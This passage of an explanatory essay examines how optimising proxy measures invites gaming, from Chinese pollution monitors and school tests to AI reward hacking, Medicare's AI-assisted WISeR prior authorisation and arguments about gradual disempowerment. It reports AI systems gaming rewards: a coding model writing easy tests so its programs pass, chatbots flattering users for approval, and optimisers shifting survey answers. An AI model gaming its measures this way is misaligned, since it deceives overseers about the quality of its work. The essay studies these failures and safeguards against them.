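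In 2016 the central government tried to end local interference by handing the pollution monitoring stations to six private firms, which it chose and paid. Fisman, Wang and Ye (*Strategic Capture of Monitors*, 2025) found that cities responded by giving these firms other work. The probability that a city gave a contract to the firm running its monitors rose by 16.6 percentage points, from a base of 12.5 per cent. After such a contract, reported pollution fell by 3.3 to 5 per cent, while satellite readings showed no significant change.

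Satellite data are imprecise and could miss a real improvement of that size. But cities also took fewer actions against polluters near the stations, which is hard to reconcile with a real clean-up. As in Gujarat, someone other than the city chose and paid the monitor. The weakness was that the firms could still sell other services to the cities they monitored.

### Tests that nobody has prepared for

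A school cannot drill its pupils for a test it does not expect. In 1987 a large American school district replaced the test it used to judge schools. Maths scores among eight- and nine-year-olds fell by about half a school year, then recovered by 1990 as schools got used to the new test.

Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991), in *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, then gave the old test to pupils in 36 of the district's schools. These pupils scored about four months lower than the pupils of 1986, whom they should have matched if the recovery had come from better maths. They also scored about six months lower than the district's pupils did on the new test. Lack of effort does not seem to explain this, because another group did about as well on an unofficial version of the new test as on the official one. The reading results were less clear, since the median school scored about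 the same on the old and new tests in 1990.

Keeping a test the same makes it better for tracking progress but easier to coach for. *The Consequences of Using One Assessment System To Pursue Two Objectives* (Neal, 2013) therefore argues for using one test to measure pupils and another to judge their teachers. In a scheme that Barlevy and Neal proposed in 2012, the format of the teachers' test changes each time and officials use only the rankings. The United States already has a low-stakes national test, the National Assessment of Educational Progress. *Test-Based Accountability in K–12 Education* (Ho and Polikoff, 2025) discusses it alongside the tests that states use to judge schools. A second test costs money and takes classroom time, and it stays informative only while officials resist attaching rewards to it.

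AI developers can also hold measures back from training. *Explore or Converge?* (2026) trained several versions of an image generator until each scored close to 6.0 on a model of visual appeal, then compared them on measures not used in training. With the researchers' preferred method, quality on these other measures held up until the appeal score reached about 7, then slipped slightly. A developer could use such a decline to decide when to stop training, which is known as early stopping. But a developer who tries 50 versions and releases the one with the best held-back score has made that score a target too.

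Surprise inspections also have limits, because staff may work differently once they know the inspectors have arrived. *Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys at US Hospitals* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) found that patients admitted during an unannounced inspection were less likely to die. Healthcare Dive gives the 30-day death rates as 7.03 per cent in inspection weeks and 7.21 per cent in other weeks, a difference of about one patient in 550. Miller's *Under Scrutiny* reports that the researchers suspected that staff were more vigilant, because the effect did not seem related to what inspectors check. This means that the inspectors saw better care than usual.

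### Hiding how much each measure counts

Another option is to publish the measures but not their weights. Suppose a worker has ten hours to divide between two tasks. One task will pay $3 an hour and the other $1, but a coin toss will decide which pays more only after the work is done. Spending all ten hours on one task earns either $30 or $10, while spending five hours on each guarantees $20. The average is the same, so a worker who dislikes risk will split the time evenly.

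Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, show that opaque rules can work better than open ones when workers know which task is easier for them and the employer does not. Opaque rules expose workers to more risk, so they want higher pay. Open rules do better if the worker has no such private knowledge, hardly minds risk, or does work in which balancing effort across tasks matters little.

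This is a poor safeguard for most AI training, which usually maximises average reward. A system trained this way has no reason to avoid the gamble. If one task were even slightly easier, the system would spend all ten hours on it, just as it would if both tasks were certain to pay $2.

### When more measures help

The National Academies, the American scientific advisory body, describe using complementary measures to make up for the limits of any one of them. This works well against random error. In the example of the foundation's grant applications, a score of 4 from one assessor implied an expected value of 2. An average score of 4 from four assessors with independent errors implies 3.2. If all four make the same error, an average of 4 still implies only 2.

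A new measure helps most against deliberate optimisation if it covers something the other measures leave out. If the care home's inspectors also recorded the hours that staff spend keeping residents company, managers could no longer cut those hours unnoticed. Counting completed forms instead would give staff another reason to spend less time with residents.

How a system combines its measures also matters. A plan that scores 10, 10 and 1 has a higher average than one that scores 6, 6 and 6, but a much worse lowest score. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) describes a more sophisticated way to protect against the worst case. The system is trained to do well even if the true aim is the least favourable one that is still correlated with the proxy. In the paper's experiments, this gave better worst-case results than earlier methods.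 A system trained this way may lose some average performance because it also guards against aims that nobody has.

Fixing a measure's flaws one at a time may not be enough. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that correcting a single bias in a reward model redirects optimisation pressure to other biases. For example, a chatbot that is no longer rewarded for long answers might earn higher rewards by sounding more confident.

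### Searching less hard

Developers can also keep the same proxy but limit how far they optimise for it. The usual method is to penalise a model for straying from its original behaviour, but this fails if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed. *MONA* (2025) adds that such penalties are hard to tune, and that the size of a change in behaviour is a poor guide to its danger.

Quantilisation limits the search in a different way. The system ranks the actions that a trusted source, such as a careful human planner, might take, and picks at random from the best few per cent. Suppose 1,000 plans have scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, and the highest-scoring plan exploits an error and would be disastrous.

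| Rule | Average score | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Pick any plan at random | 50 | 0.1% |
| Pick at random from the top 100 | 95 | 1% |
| Pick at random from the top 10 | 99.5 | 10% |
| Pick the highest-scoring plan | 100 | 100% |

In general, if the system picks from the top fraction q, the chance of a bad action is at most:

chance of a bad action ≤ chance under the trusted source / q

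The guarantee holds even if nobody knows which plan is bad, but it covers only one decision. Over 100 separate decisions with a 1 per cent risk each, the chance of at least one disaster is 63 per cent. *Embedded Agency* also points out that lowering q seems to improve performance until the system fails, possibly without warning. It adds that a quantilising system has no special reason to build successors that quantilise. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) leaves open how a system could set its own threshold.

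Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), predicts that limiting optimisation would reduce performance too much to be worthwhile. In the table, choosing from the top 100 loses only five points. The loss would be far greater on a problem that only one plan in a million solves, which is often the kind of problem people most want powerful AI to solve.

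The DeepMind plan is more positive about MONA, which limits how far ahead a model is trained to plan. Suppose a coding model writes tests and then writes a program that must pass them. If training rewards only the final result, the model can learn to write easy tests. Under MONA, an overseer judges the tests when the model writes them, and the program's later success does not affect the reward for them. The plan reports that this avoided the problem in experiments with language models. MONA does not prevent tricks that fit within a single step, and the model may not learn good strategies that the overseer fails to recognise.

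### Treating the stated objective as evidence

In 2017 Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed that a system should treat its stated objective as an observation of what its designers want, as *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019) describes. The system can reason with Bayes' rule:

P(aim given the instruction) ∝ P(instruction given the aim) × P(aim)

Suppose a city tests a traffic system only on main roads, none of which pass a school, and then tells it to minimise journey times. The system finds a shortcut past a school that saves each driver two minutes. The city may care only about time, or it may also care about children's safety but have had no reason to mention it before. It would have given the same instruction in either case, so the instruction is not evidence for one aim over the other.

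If the system gives the second aim a 20 per cent probability, and the danger would then be as bad as losing 50 minutes per driver, the shortcut's expected gain is 2 − 0.2 × 50 = −8 minutes per driver. The system should therefore avoid the shortcut or ask. A system that took the instruction literally would send every driver past the school.

The calculation goes wrong if nobody has included safety among the possible aims. *Conservative Agency* similarly warns that designers may be unable to list a reasonable set of possible objectives. It instead proposes penalising actions that greatly change the system's ability to pursue other goals, which discourages irreversible steps even when nobody has thought of the specific harm. Both approaches make a system more cautious, and therefore less useful when the literal instruction was right.

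### Asking users what they want to see

Social media companies can get more direct evidence about the aim by asking people. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes how Facebook asks randomly chosen users to rate, from 1 to 5, how well the short video they have just seen matches their interests. Few people answer, so Facebook trains a small model to predict the answers from the main ranking system's existing predictions. The model's score then moves a video modestly up or down the feed.

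Facebook's new model is right 63 per cent of the time when it identifies a video as matching someone's interests, up from 48 per cent for the previous rule. In an experiment with more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4 per cent, low ratings fell by 6.8 per cent and total engagement rose by 5.2 per cent.

These results show that a platform can use surveys at scale without losing its audience. They are weaker evidence that users benefit, because Meta used the same kind of survey answer to train the model and to judge its success. A video can match someone's interests and still keep them up until two in the morning. A better test would use a separate question that the ranking system is never trained on, such as whether people were glad a week later that they had spent time watching.

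### Reward models that are harder to fool

Chatbot developers can check a reward model for exploitable errors before they train against it. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight open reward models on pairs of answers, one good and one altered to exploit the model. The models picked the good answer in 68 to 84 per cent of pairs on average, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

The averages hide some serious weaknesses. On an attack called "hedge stripping", which presumably removes expressions of doubt from an answer, one model preferred the good answer only 21 per cent of the time. Training a chatbot against that model would probably teach it to sound certain. Size did not solve the problem, since the largest model did worse than several smaller ones on most kinds of attack.

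*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, discusses penalising answers for which the reward model's estimate is less trustworthy. A simple version is:

adjusted score = predicted rating − k × uncertainty

Subtracting k times the uncertainty from an answer's predicted rating blocks some exploits, but it also penalises good answers that are unusual. If k is 1, an answer with a predicted rating of 10 and an uncertainty of 4 gets 6, so it scores lower than a safer answer with a predicted rating of 8 and an uncertainty of 1, which gets 7.

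Developers can estimate the uncertainty by training several reward models and checking how much they disagree. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites research which found that using such groups of models reduces reward hacking but doesn't eliminate it. This may be because models trained on the same human ratings can all make the same mistakes, which checking for disagreement would miss.

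### Which safeguards have worked outside the laboratory

| Safeguard | Best evidence discussed here | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Independent auditors | Randomised trial at 473 plants | Auditors and checkers may collude later |
| Automated monitors | Readings before and after automation in 123 cities | Officials can clean only near the sensors or win over the operators |
| Held-back tests | Retests of pupils in one district and in Chicago | They become targets once rewards depend on them |
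| Ranking by user surveys | Experiment with over 10 million users | Meta judged success partly by the same survey |
| Robust reward models, worst-case training and short-sighted training | Computer experiments | Training may find errors that the experiments missed |
| Hidden weights, quantilisation and uncertainty about the aim | Mostly theory | They depend on assumptions that are hard to check |

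The Gujarat trial is the strongest of these studies because it measured both the honesty of the reports and the pollution itself. The Chinese automation study shows that reports became more accurate, but not that automation made the air cleaner. Researchers in both studies could check the proxy against a physical quantity, using a second instrument or a satellite. Nobody has an equally independent way to measure whether a video feed or a chatbot has improved someone's life, so the safeguards with the best field evidence are also the hardest to apply to these products.

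## What the record predicts for societies that delegate optimisation to AI

Social media companies have let software optimise engagement for more than a decade, and governments have begun to use AI to help decide how to spend public money. One well-documented case is WISeR, a pilot in Medicare, the US federal health insurance programme mainly for people over 65. Medicare has traditionally paid for most procedures without requiring doctors to get approval first, but on 1 January 2026 the pilot began to require it for more than a dozen procedures in six states. Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* reports that private technology companies review the requests, and that the agency in charge invited them to use AI.

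### Savings as a target in Medicare

Each company earns a percentage of the spending that its reviews prevent, according to the *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications (RFA)* (2025) from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare. The aim is to reduce wasteful care, and money saved is the proxy.

Medicare has plenty of waste to find. It pays for each service, which rewards doctors for doing more, and CMS cites an estimate that Medicare spent between $1.9 billion and $5.8 billion on low-value services in 2022. KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare’s New WISeR Model* reports that spending on skin substitutes, which doctors use on slow-healing wounds, ranged from $143 a person in Ohio to $674 in Oklahoma.

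Earlier approval schemes also seem to have worked. After Medicare began requiring approval for certain outpatient procedures, its half-yearly spending on five of them fell from $51 million in late 2019 to $35 million in late 2023. An evaluation of a similar scheme for scheduled ambulance journeys found no increase in emergency visits, hospital stays or deaths. But CMS calls paying reviewers a share of the savings a novel approach, so these results are weak evidence about how reviewers behave when they profit from refusals.

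Suppose a company keeps 10 per cent of the savings. It earns $100 by wrongly refusing a $1,000 injection, and loses it if the patient wins an appeal. If only one in ten such patients wins, the company still earns an average of $90 per refusal. A human clinician must review every denial, and CMS monitors accuracy, speed and quality of care. Whether wrongful refusals are profitable therefore depends on how many patients appeal and how closely CMS checks.

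Early in the trial, between January and March, CMS wrote to four of the six companies about backlogs, missing paperwork and denial patterns it questioned. In *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026), doctors and patients called the trial "horrendous", while federal officials defended advance approval as a way to reduce fraud and contain costs. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, sued to obtain the records. Its account, *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026), describes widespread delays and denials, and reports of harm to patients. *His Back Injection Entered Original Medicare's New AI Review* (Terzo, 2026) reports 5,944 denials and an 83-day wait.

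The records are good evidence that the pilot began badly, but they only suggest gaming. A count of denials does not show how many were wrong, and a rushed launch could have caused the backlogs as easily as the payment rule could.

Private employers delegate decisions too. *Equal Provision, Unequal Benefit* (Khan, Kaplan and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that more than a quarter of European workplaces use data analytics to monitor staff. It also describes software that sets schedules, rates productivity, and rewards or punishes workers by formula.

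### The argument for expecting worse

In these cases AI does part of the work of raising a proxy that people chose. If it did most of that work across an economy or a government, the results could be worse than anything in the older record. The argument has four premises:

1. The objectives that people give AI systems will be proxies.
2. AI systems will search for ways to raise those proxies harder than officials do.
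3. The human reluctance that has limited gaming will weaken.
4. People will find the resulting errors hard to notice or undo.

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano made an influential version of this argument. He claimed that easily measured goals are already easier to pursue than others, and that machine learning will widen the difference because it can try so many more strategies. One of his examples contrasts raising people's reported life satisfaction with helping them live good lives. He thought that a growing ability to "get what we can measure" could lead to a "slow-rolling catastrophe".

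This could happen without anyone building a robot that kills people. In a later discussion of the post, Christiano explained that developers would probably prevent obvious disasters. Videos of the systems' behaviour would still look fine to the people rating them, and the problems would involve facts too complicated for humans to follow. He also thought people would most likely solve the underlying problem well enough to avoid catastrophe.

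### Whether a proxy has to fail

The objectives that societies give AI seem almost certain to be proxies. *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* points out that whoever designs a measure has limited time and resources, and cannot use information about the distant future. Journal editors, for example, would like to know whether other researchers will be able to replicate a study, but they have to decide whether to publish it before anyone has tried.

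John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024), in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, make the more general claim that whenever someone rewards or selects by an imperfect proxy, this creates a pressure that tends to make the proxy a worse guide to the goal. They find this pattern in brains and animals as well as in institutions. For example, peahens that choose mates by their tails favour males that grow bigger tails, whether or not those males are healthier. The dead rats in the title come from a scheme that paid rat catchers for each tail they handed in. According to an interview published by the University of Bonn (2023), live rats without tails soon appeared in the city, presumably because the catchers had let them go to breed.

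However, this pressure need not make a measure useless. John and colleagues note that proxy failure is often only partial, and much of their work examines what limits it. For example, a peacock with too large a tail is easy prey, and a company that pays bonuses for the wrong work loses money to its competitors. The four-hour target in English emergency departments appears to have saved lives even though departments gamed it, because treating people sooner was useful in itself.

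The peacock and the company are both limited by something that a better score cannot overcome. A country that let AI maximise its GDP would have fewer limits of this kind. Rival countries might overtake it if its growth were fake, but they would not punish it for making its own people miserable. Its voters could punish it for that if they noticed and still had the power to change course.

### Harder search and better measurement

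AI makes proxies more dangerous only if it helps people pursue easily measured goals more than their other goals. *Critiquing “What failure looks like”* identifies this assumption as part of Christiano's argument. The assumption is open to doubt because AI can also improve the measures. A school could replace a short multiple-choice test with an hour of questions adapted to each pupil, and a statistical office could interview people at length about their lives instead of asking for one number.

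Better measurement can more than make up for harder search. In the earlier example of a foundation choosing between grant applications, the best-scoring of 100 was worth about 1.8 when errors and true values varied equally. If AI cut the variance of the errors to a quarter and searched a million applications, both changes would help the foundation, and the best-scoring application would be worth more than 4.

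But this calculation assumes that the errors are random and thin-tailed. If the proxy leaves something out altogether, measuring the proxy more accurately does not correct the omission. A Medicare reviewer with a perfect estimate of the savings would still have no financial reason to care about a patient's pain.

AI also cannot measure outcomes that have not happened yet. It may take 20 years to learn whether a nursery place improved a child's life. An AI system could predict the answer, but the prediction would be another proxy, and a government that optimised it could end up choosing policies whose benefits the system had overestimated.

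### The loss of human reluctance

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people partly because they cannot run without them. Officials use discretion when they apply rules, and soldiers and police can refuse orders. If AI takes over these jobs, institutions will lose a check that nobody designed. Where institutions already have bad incentives, AI may follow those incentives more effectively than people did.

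Most Chicago teachers do not seem to have cheated seriously, even when test scores mattered a great deal. Conscience was probably one reason, and fear of discovery must have been another. If the same AI system ran the tests in every classroom, it would probably cheat in nearly all of them or in nearly none. Cheating that widespread would be harder to detect, because Jacob and Levitt found suspects by looking for classrooms that differed from the rest.

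But human discretion also allows bribery and favouritism, and Kulveit and colleagues accept that AI could make government more efficient and reduce low-level corruption. Developers can also train AI systems to refuse harmful instructions, though the experiments on o3 suggest that such behaviour may depend on what the model predicts its grader will reward. Medicare has tried to keep a human check by requiring a clinician to review every denial, which can work only if clinicians have the time and independence to disagree with the software.

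This premise rests on much less evidence than the claim that objectives will be proxies. Studies of hospitals and schools show how people respond to targets, but do not compare human staff with AI staff facing the same target.

### Noticing and undoing mistakes

Kulveit and colleagues describe an economy that looks healthy because technology is advancing and GDP is growing, while people have steadily less influence over what it produces. They expect people who lose influence in one area to lose it in others too. If AI replaced most human workers, for instance, governments would get more of their revenue from AI companies and less from taxing wages. They might then be less responsive to voters, as some oil-funded governments already are.

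Norway is a counterexample, since it grew rich from oil and remained a democracy, but it had strong democratic institutions before it found the oil. Norway's experience is therefore more reassuring for countries that already have such institutions when AI takes over the work.

In the discussion of Christiano's post, Carl Shulman objected that the long, slow decline it describes would be unstable and would soon give way to recovery or to something much worse. He argued that people with fairly well-behaved AI would use it to build better AI and to reverse harms such as manipulative feeds that maximise clicks. If they had already lost the power to reverse such harms, they would soon lose almost all control.

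People noticed some recent mistakes quickly. OpenAI began withdrawing its flattering GPT-4o update three days after releasing it, and CMS was questioning its contractors within weeks. But both problems were easy to notice, and the public didn't see the CMS letters until late October, after the lawsuit.

A decision is also easier to undo while the old arrangements still exist. Medicare could end its pilot tomorrow and go back to paying claims as before. Kulveit and colleagues warn that firms and workers will stop investing in skills that they expect AI to replace. After 20 years of automated reviews, few people might still know how to do the job.

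### Slow adoption and a gentler past

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who argue that people should treat AI as a normal technology, doubt that such changes will come quickly. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they say that AI's benefits and risks arise when people deploy it, not when developers build it. Companies first have to turn models into products, users have to learn to work with them, and organisations and laws often have to change. Air traffic control, for example, still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, despite the obvious drawbacks. Narayanan and Kapoor think these delays will persist even if AI capabilities advance rapidly, and that they give people many chances to intervene.

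*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) also criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment for assuming uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stopped for a decade, institutions would have more time to learn which decisions they should not delegate.

Survey evidence partly supports the view that adoption is slow. *Associations of artificial intelligence use at work with psychological distress* (Bather, Cuevas and colleagues, 2026) reports that 52 per cent of employed Americans had used AI at work by March 2026. The most common use was searching for information or technical help. Only 4 per cent had used it to manage logistics or supply chains, one of the few listed tasks that clearly involve allocating resources. AI use can therefore become common among workers before many institutions delegate decisions to it.

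Governments can still delegate quickly when they want to. The call for applicants to the WISeR pilot went out in June 2025, and companies were reviewing requests about six months later. The pilot also supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view, because CMS kept the power to intervene and used it. Slow adoption gives people more time to correct mistakes, but it does not make a bad proxy safe.

A separate objection is that no government has ever optimised GDP single-mindedly. Governments that wanted growth also ran courts, schools and pension schemes, and many lost elections when they neglected these services. So satisfaction stalled in rich countries while their governments were optimising GDP only fairly weakly.

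The past is an uncertain guide to a future in which AI pursues GDP much harder. If people compare their incomes with their neighbours', equal gains will cancel out however hard anyone pursues growth, so AI need not make that problem worse. Side effects and gaming of the measure could get much worse, because nothing in the objective of a system that optimises only for output would make it stop where past governments did.

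### What would happen to output and satisfaction

Nobody has observed an AI system running an economy to maximise GDP or reported life satisfaction, so the entries in the next two tables are inferences, except for the last column of each, which gives the closest real case. Each row assumes that one mechanism dominates, though in practice several would probably operate together.

If AI raises GDP:

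| Main mechanism | Output | Reported satisfaction | Latent satisfaction | Closest observation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Rises | Hardly changes if everyone gains equally | Hardly changes | Staff who learned that colleagues earned more |
| Side effects | Rises, partly through spending to replace what growth has damaged | Rises little or falls | Rises little or falls | China in the 1990s |
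| Rescaling | Rises | Hardly changes | Rises | Americans' ratings of their lives five years earlier |
| Gaming | The official figure rises more than true output | Rises less than the official figure implies | Rises less than the official figure implies | Autocracies' growth figures compared with night-time light |

If people tell AI to raise reported satisfaction:

| Main mechanism | Output | Reported satisfaction | Latent satisfaction | Closest observation |
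|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Could rise or fall | Rises if income gaps narrow or become less visible | Rises | Norway's wider happiness gap after tax records went online |
| Side effects | May fall, for example through shorter hours | Rises as trust, security or the environment improves | Rises | China's recovery after new employment and welfare policies |
| Rescaling | Hardly changes | Rises as people lower their standards for a high score | Hardly changes | Ukrainians' similar ratings before and during the war |
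| Gaming | Hardly changes | Rises | Hardly changes, or falls if effort moves away from useful work | Chatbots that won approval through flattery |

Adaptation would look much like comparison in the first table, except that satisfaction would be slightly higher for as long as rapid growth continued.

The first table assumes that people receive the extra income, which they might not. Kulveit and colleagues note that about 60 per cent of American GDP has gone to workers for over a century. If AI doubled output but cut the workers' share to 30 per cent, total pay would stay the same, while the income of owners of companies and other capital would rise to three and a half times its former level. The gradient between individuals implies that doubling everyone's income would raise satisfaction by 0.28 points. In this case, however, workers without investments would gain nothing unless the government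 gave them a share, and comparison with the new rich could leave them less satisfied than before.

A boom caused by AI would provide a better test of the Easterlin paradox. Two surveys of 1,000 people, taken a decade apart, can hardly detect the effect of 2 per cent annual growth. At 5 per cent, a decade of growth should add about 0.20 points to satisfaction, just above the margin of error of 0.18, and at 10 per cent about 0.38. If satisfaction stayed flat through ten years of widely shared 10 per cent growth, chance would no longer be a plausible explanation. Researchers would still need evidence other than satisfaction scores, such as how well people slept, to tell whether comparison or rescaling was the cause.

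In the second table, the instruction improves people's lives when AI reduces harmful comparisons or repairs damage, but does little for them when AI changes how they answer. An optimiser would probably change the answers where it could, because that is much easier. Persuading one person in seven to answer two points higher would raise the average about as much as doubling everyone's income.

Rescaling would strengthen this incentive. If people raise their standards as their lives improve, a new hospital or a shorter working week will increase reported satisfaction for a while and then appear to lose its effect. A system that learned from the scores would gradually stop choosing such improvements, and it might favour policies that kept people from finding out how much better their lives could be.

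These dangers depend on what the system controls. An AI that ranks proposals for clinics and bus routes, using surveys that an independent office runs, has little opportunity to influence people's answers, but it has a great deal of opportunity if it also decides what they read each day.

### Early evidence from workers

So far, researchers know most about whether AI affects the satisfaction of people who work with it. Giuntella, König and Stella followed German workers over time, which makes their study more informative than a single survey. According to Khan and colleagues, the German evidence shows no sizeable harm to wellbeing or mental health among workers in occupations exposed to AI. But workers who personally used AI tools reported somewhat lower satisfaction with their lives and jobs.

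In American data, by contrast, workers who used AI for more kinds of task were more satisfied with their lives. Bather and colleagues analysed answers from 6,238 workers in a US Census Bureau survey and counted how many of 11 kinds of task each had used AI for. A one-standard-deviation increase in that count was associated with life satisfaction 0.11 standard deviations higher, after allowing for income, occupation and other differences. More use was also associated with a 13 per cent higher prevalence of loneliness, but not with more psychological distress.

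If one standard deviation is about 2 points, the gain in satisfaction is about 0.22 points, as much as the usual gradient would predict from a 70 per cent pay rise. That seems too large to be the effect of using AI for a few more tasks. People in secure and interesting jobs may have more uses for AI, and broad categories of income and occupation do not capture that difference.

Results from Finland are mixed. *AI and Worker Well-Being* (Bryson, Kauhanen and Rouvinen, 2026) found no systematic link between AI use and job satisfaction in a 2023 survey of 5,742 employees, although people who worked with AI were more engaged. Only 9 per cent worked with it personally, so the survey could easily have missed a modest effect. *AI and Stress* (Dang and Huynh, 2026) estimates that AI adoption raised the share of Finnish workers reporting stress by 4.4 percentage points, from a base of about 17 per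 cent. The study matched adopters with similar non-adopters, but this cannot remove unmeasured differences between them. The two findings are compatible, since a job can become both more absorbing and more stressful.

All these studies mainly concern AI as a tool or as a feature of an occupation. Khan and colleagues come closer to delegation. They analysed a Eurobarometer survey in which 8,065 employees in 27 European countries reported how often algorithms performed management tasks in their workplace. Employees with more exposure tended to report slightly lower wellbeing, on a measure that combined life evaluations with being able to pay the bills. The standardised coefficient was −0.073, compared with 0.209 for employer-provided training in digital technology. Employees answered the survey only once, in spring 2024, so it cannot show whether the algorithms made anyone less satisfied. Researchers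 could learn more by following the same workers before and after an employer lets software set their hours and judge their performance.
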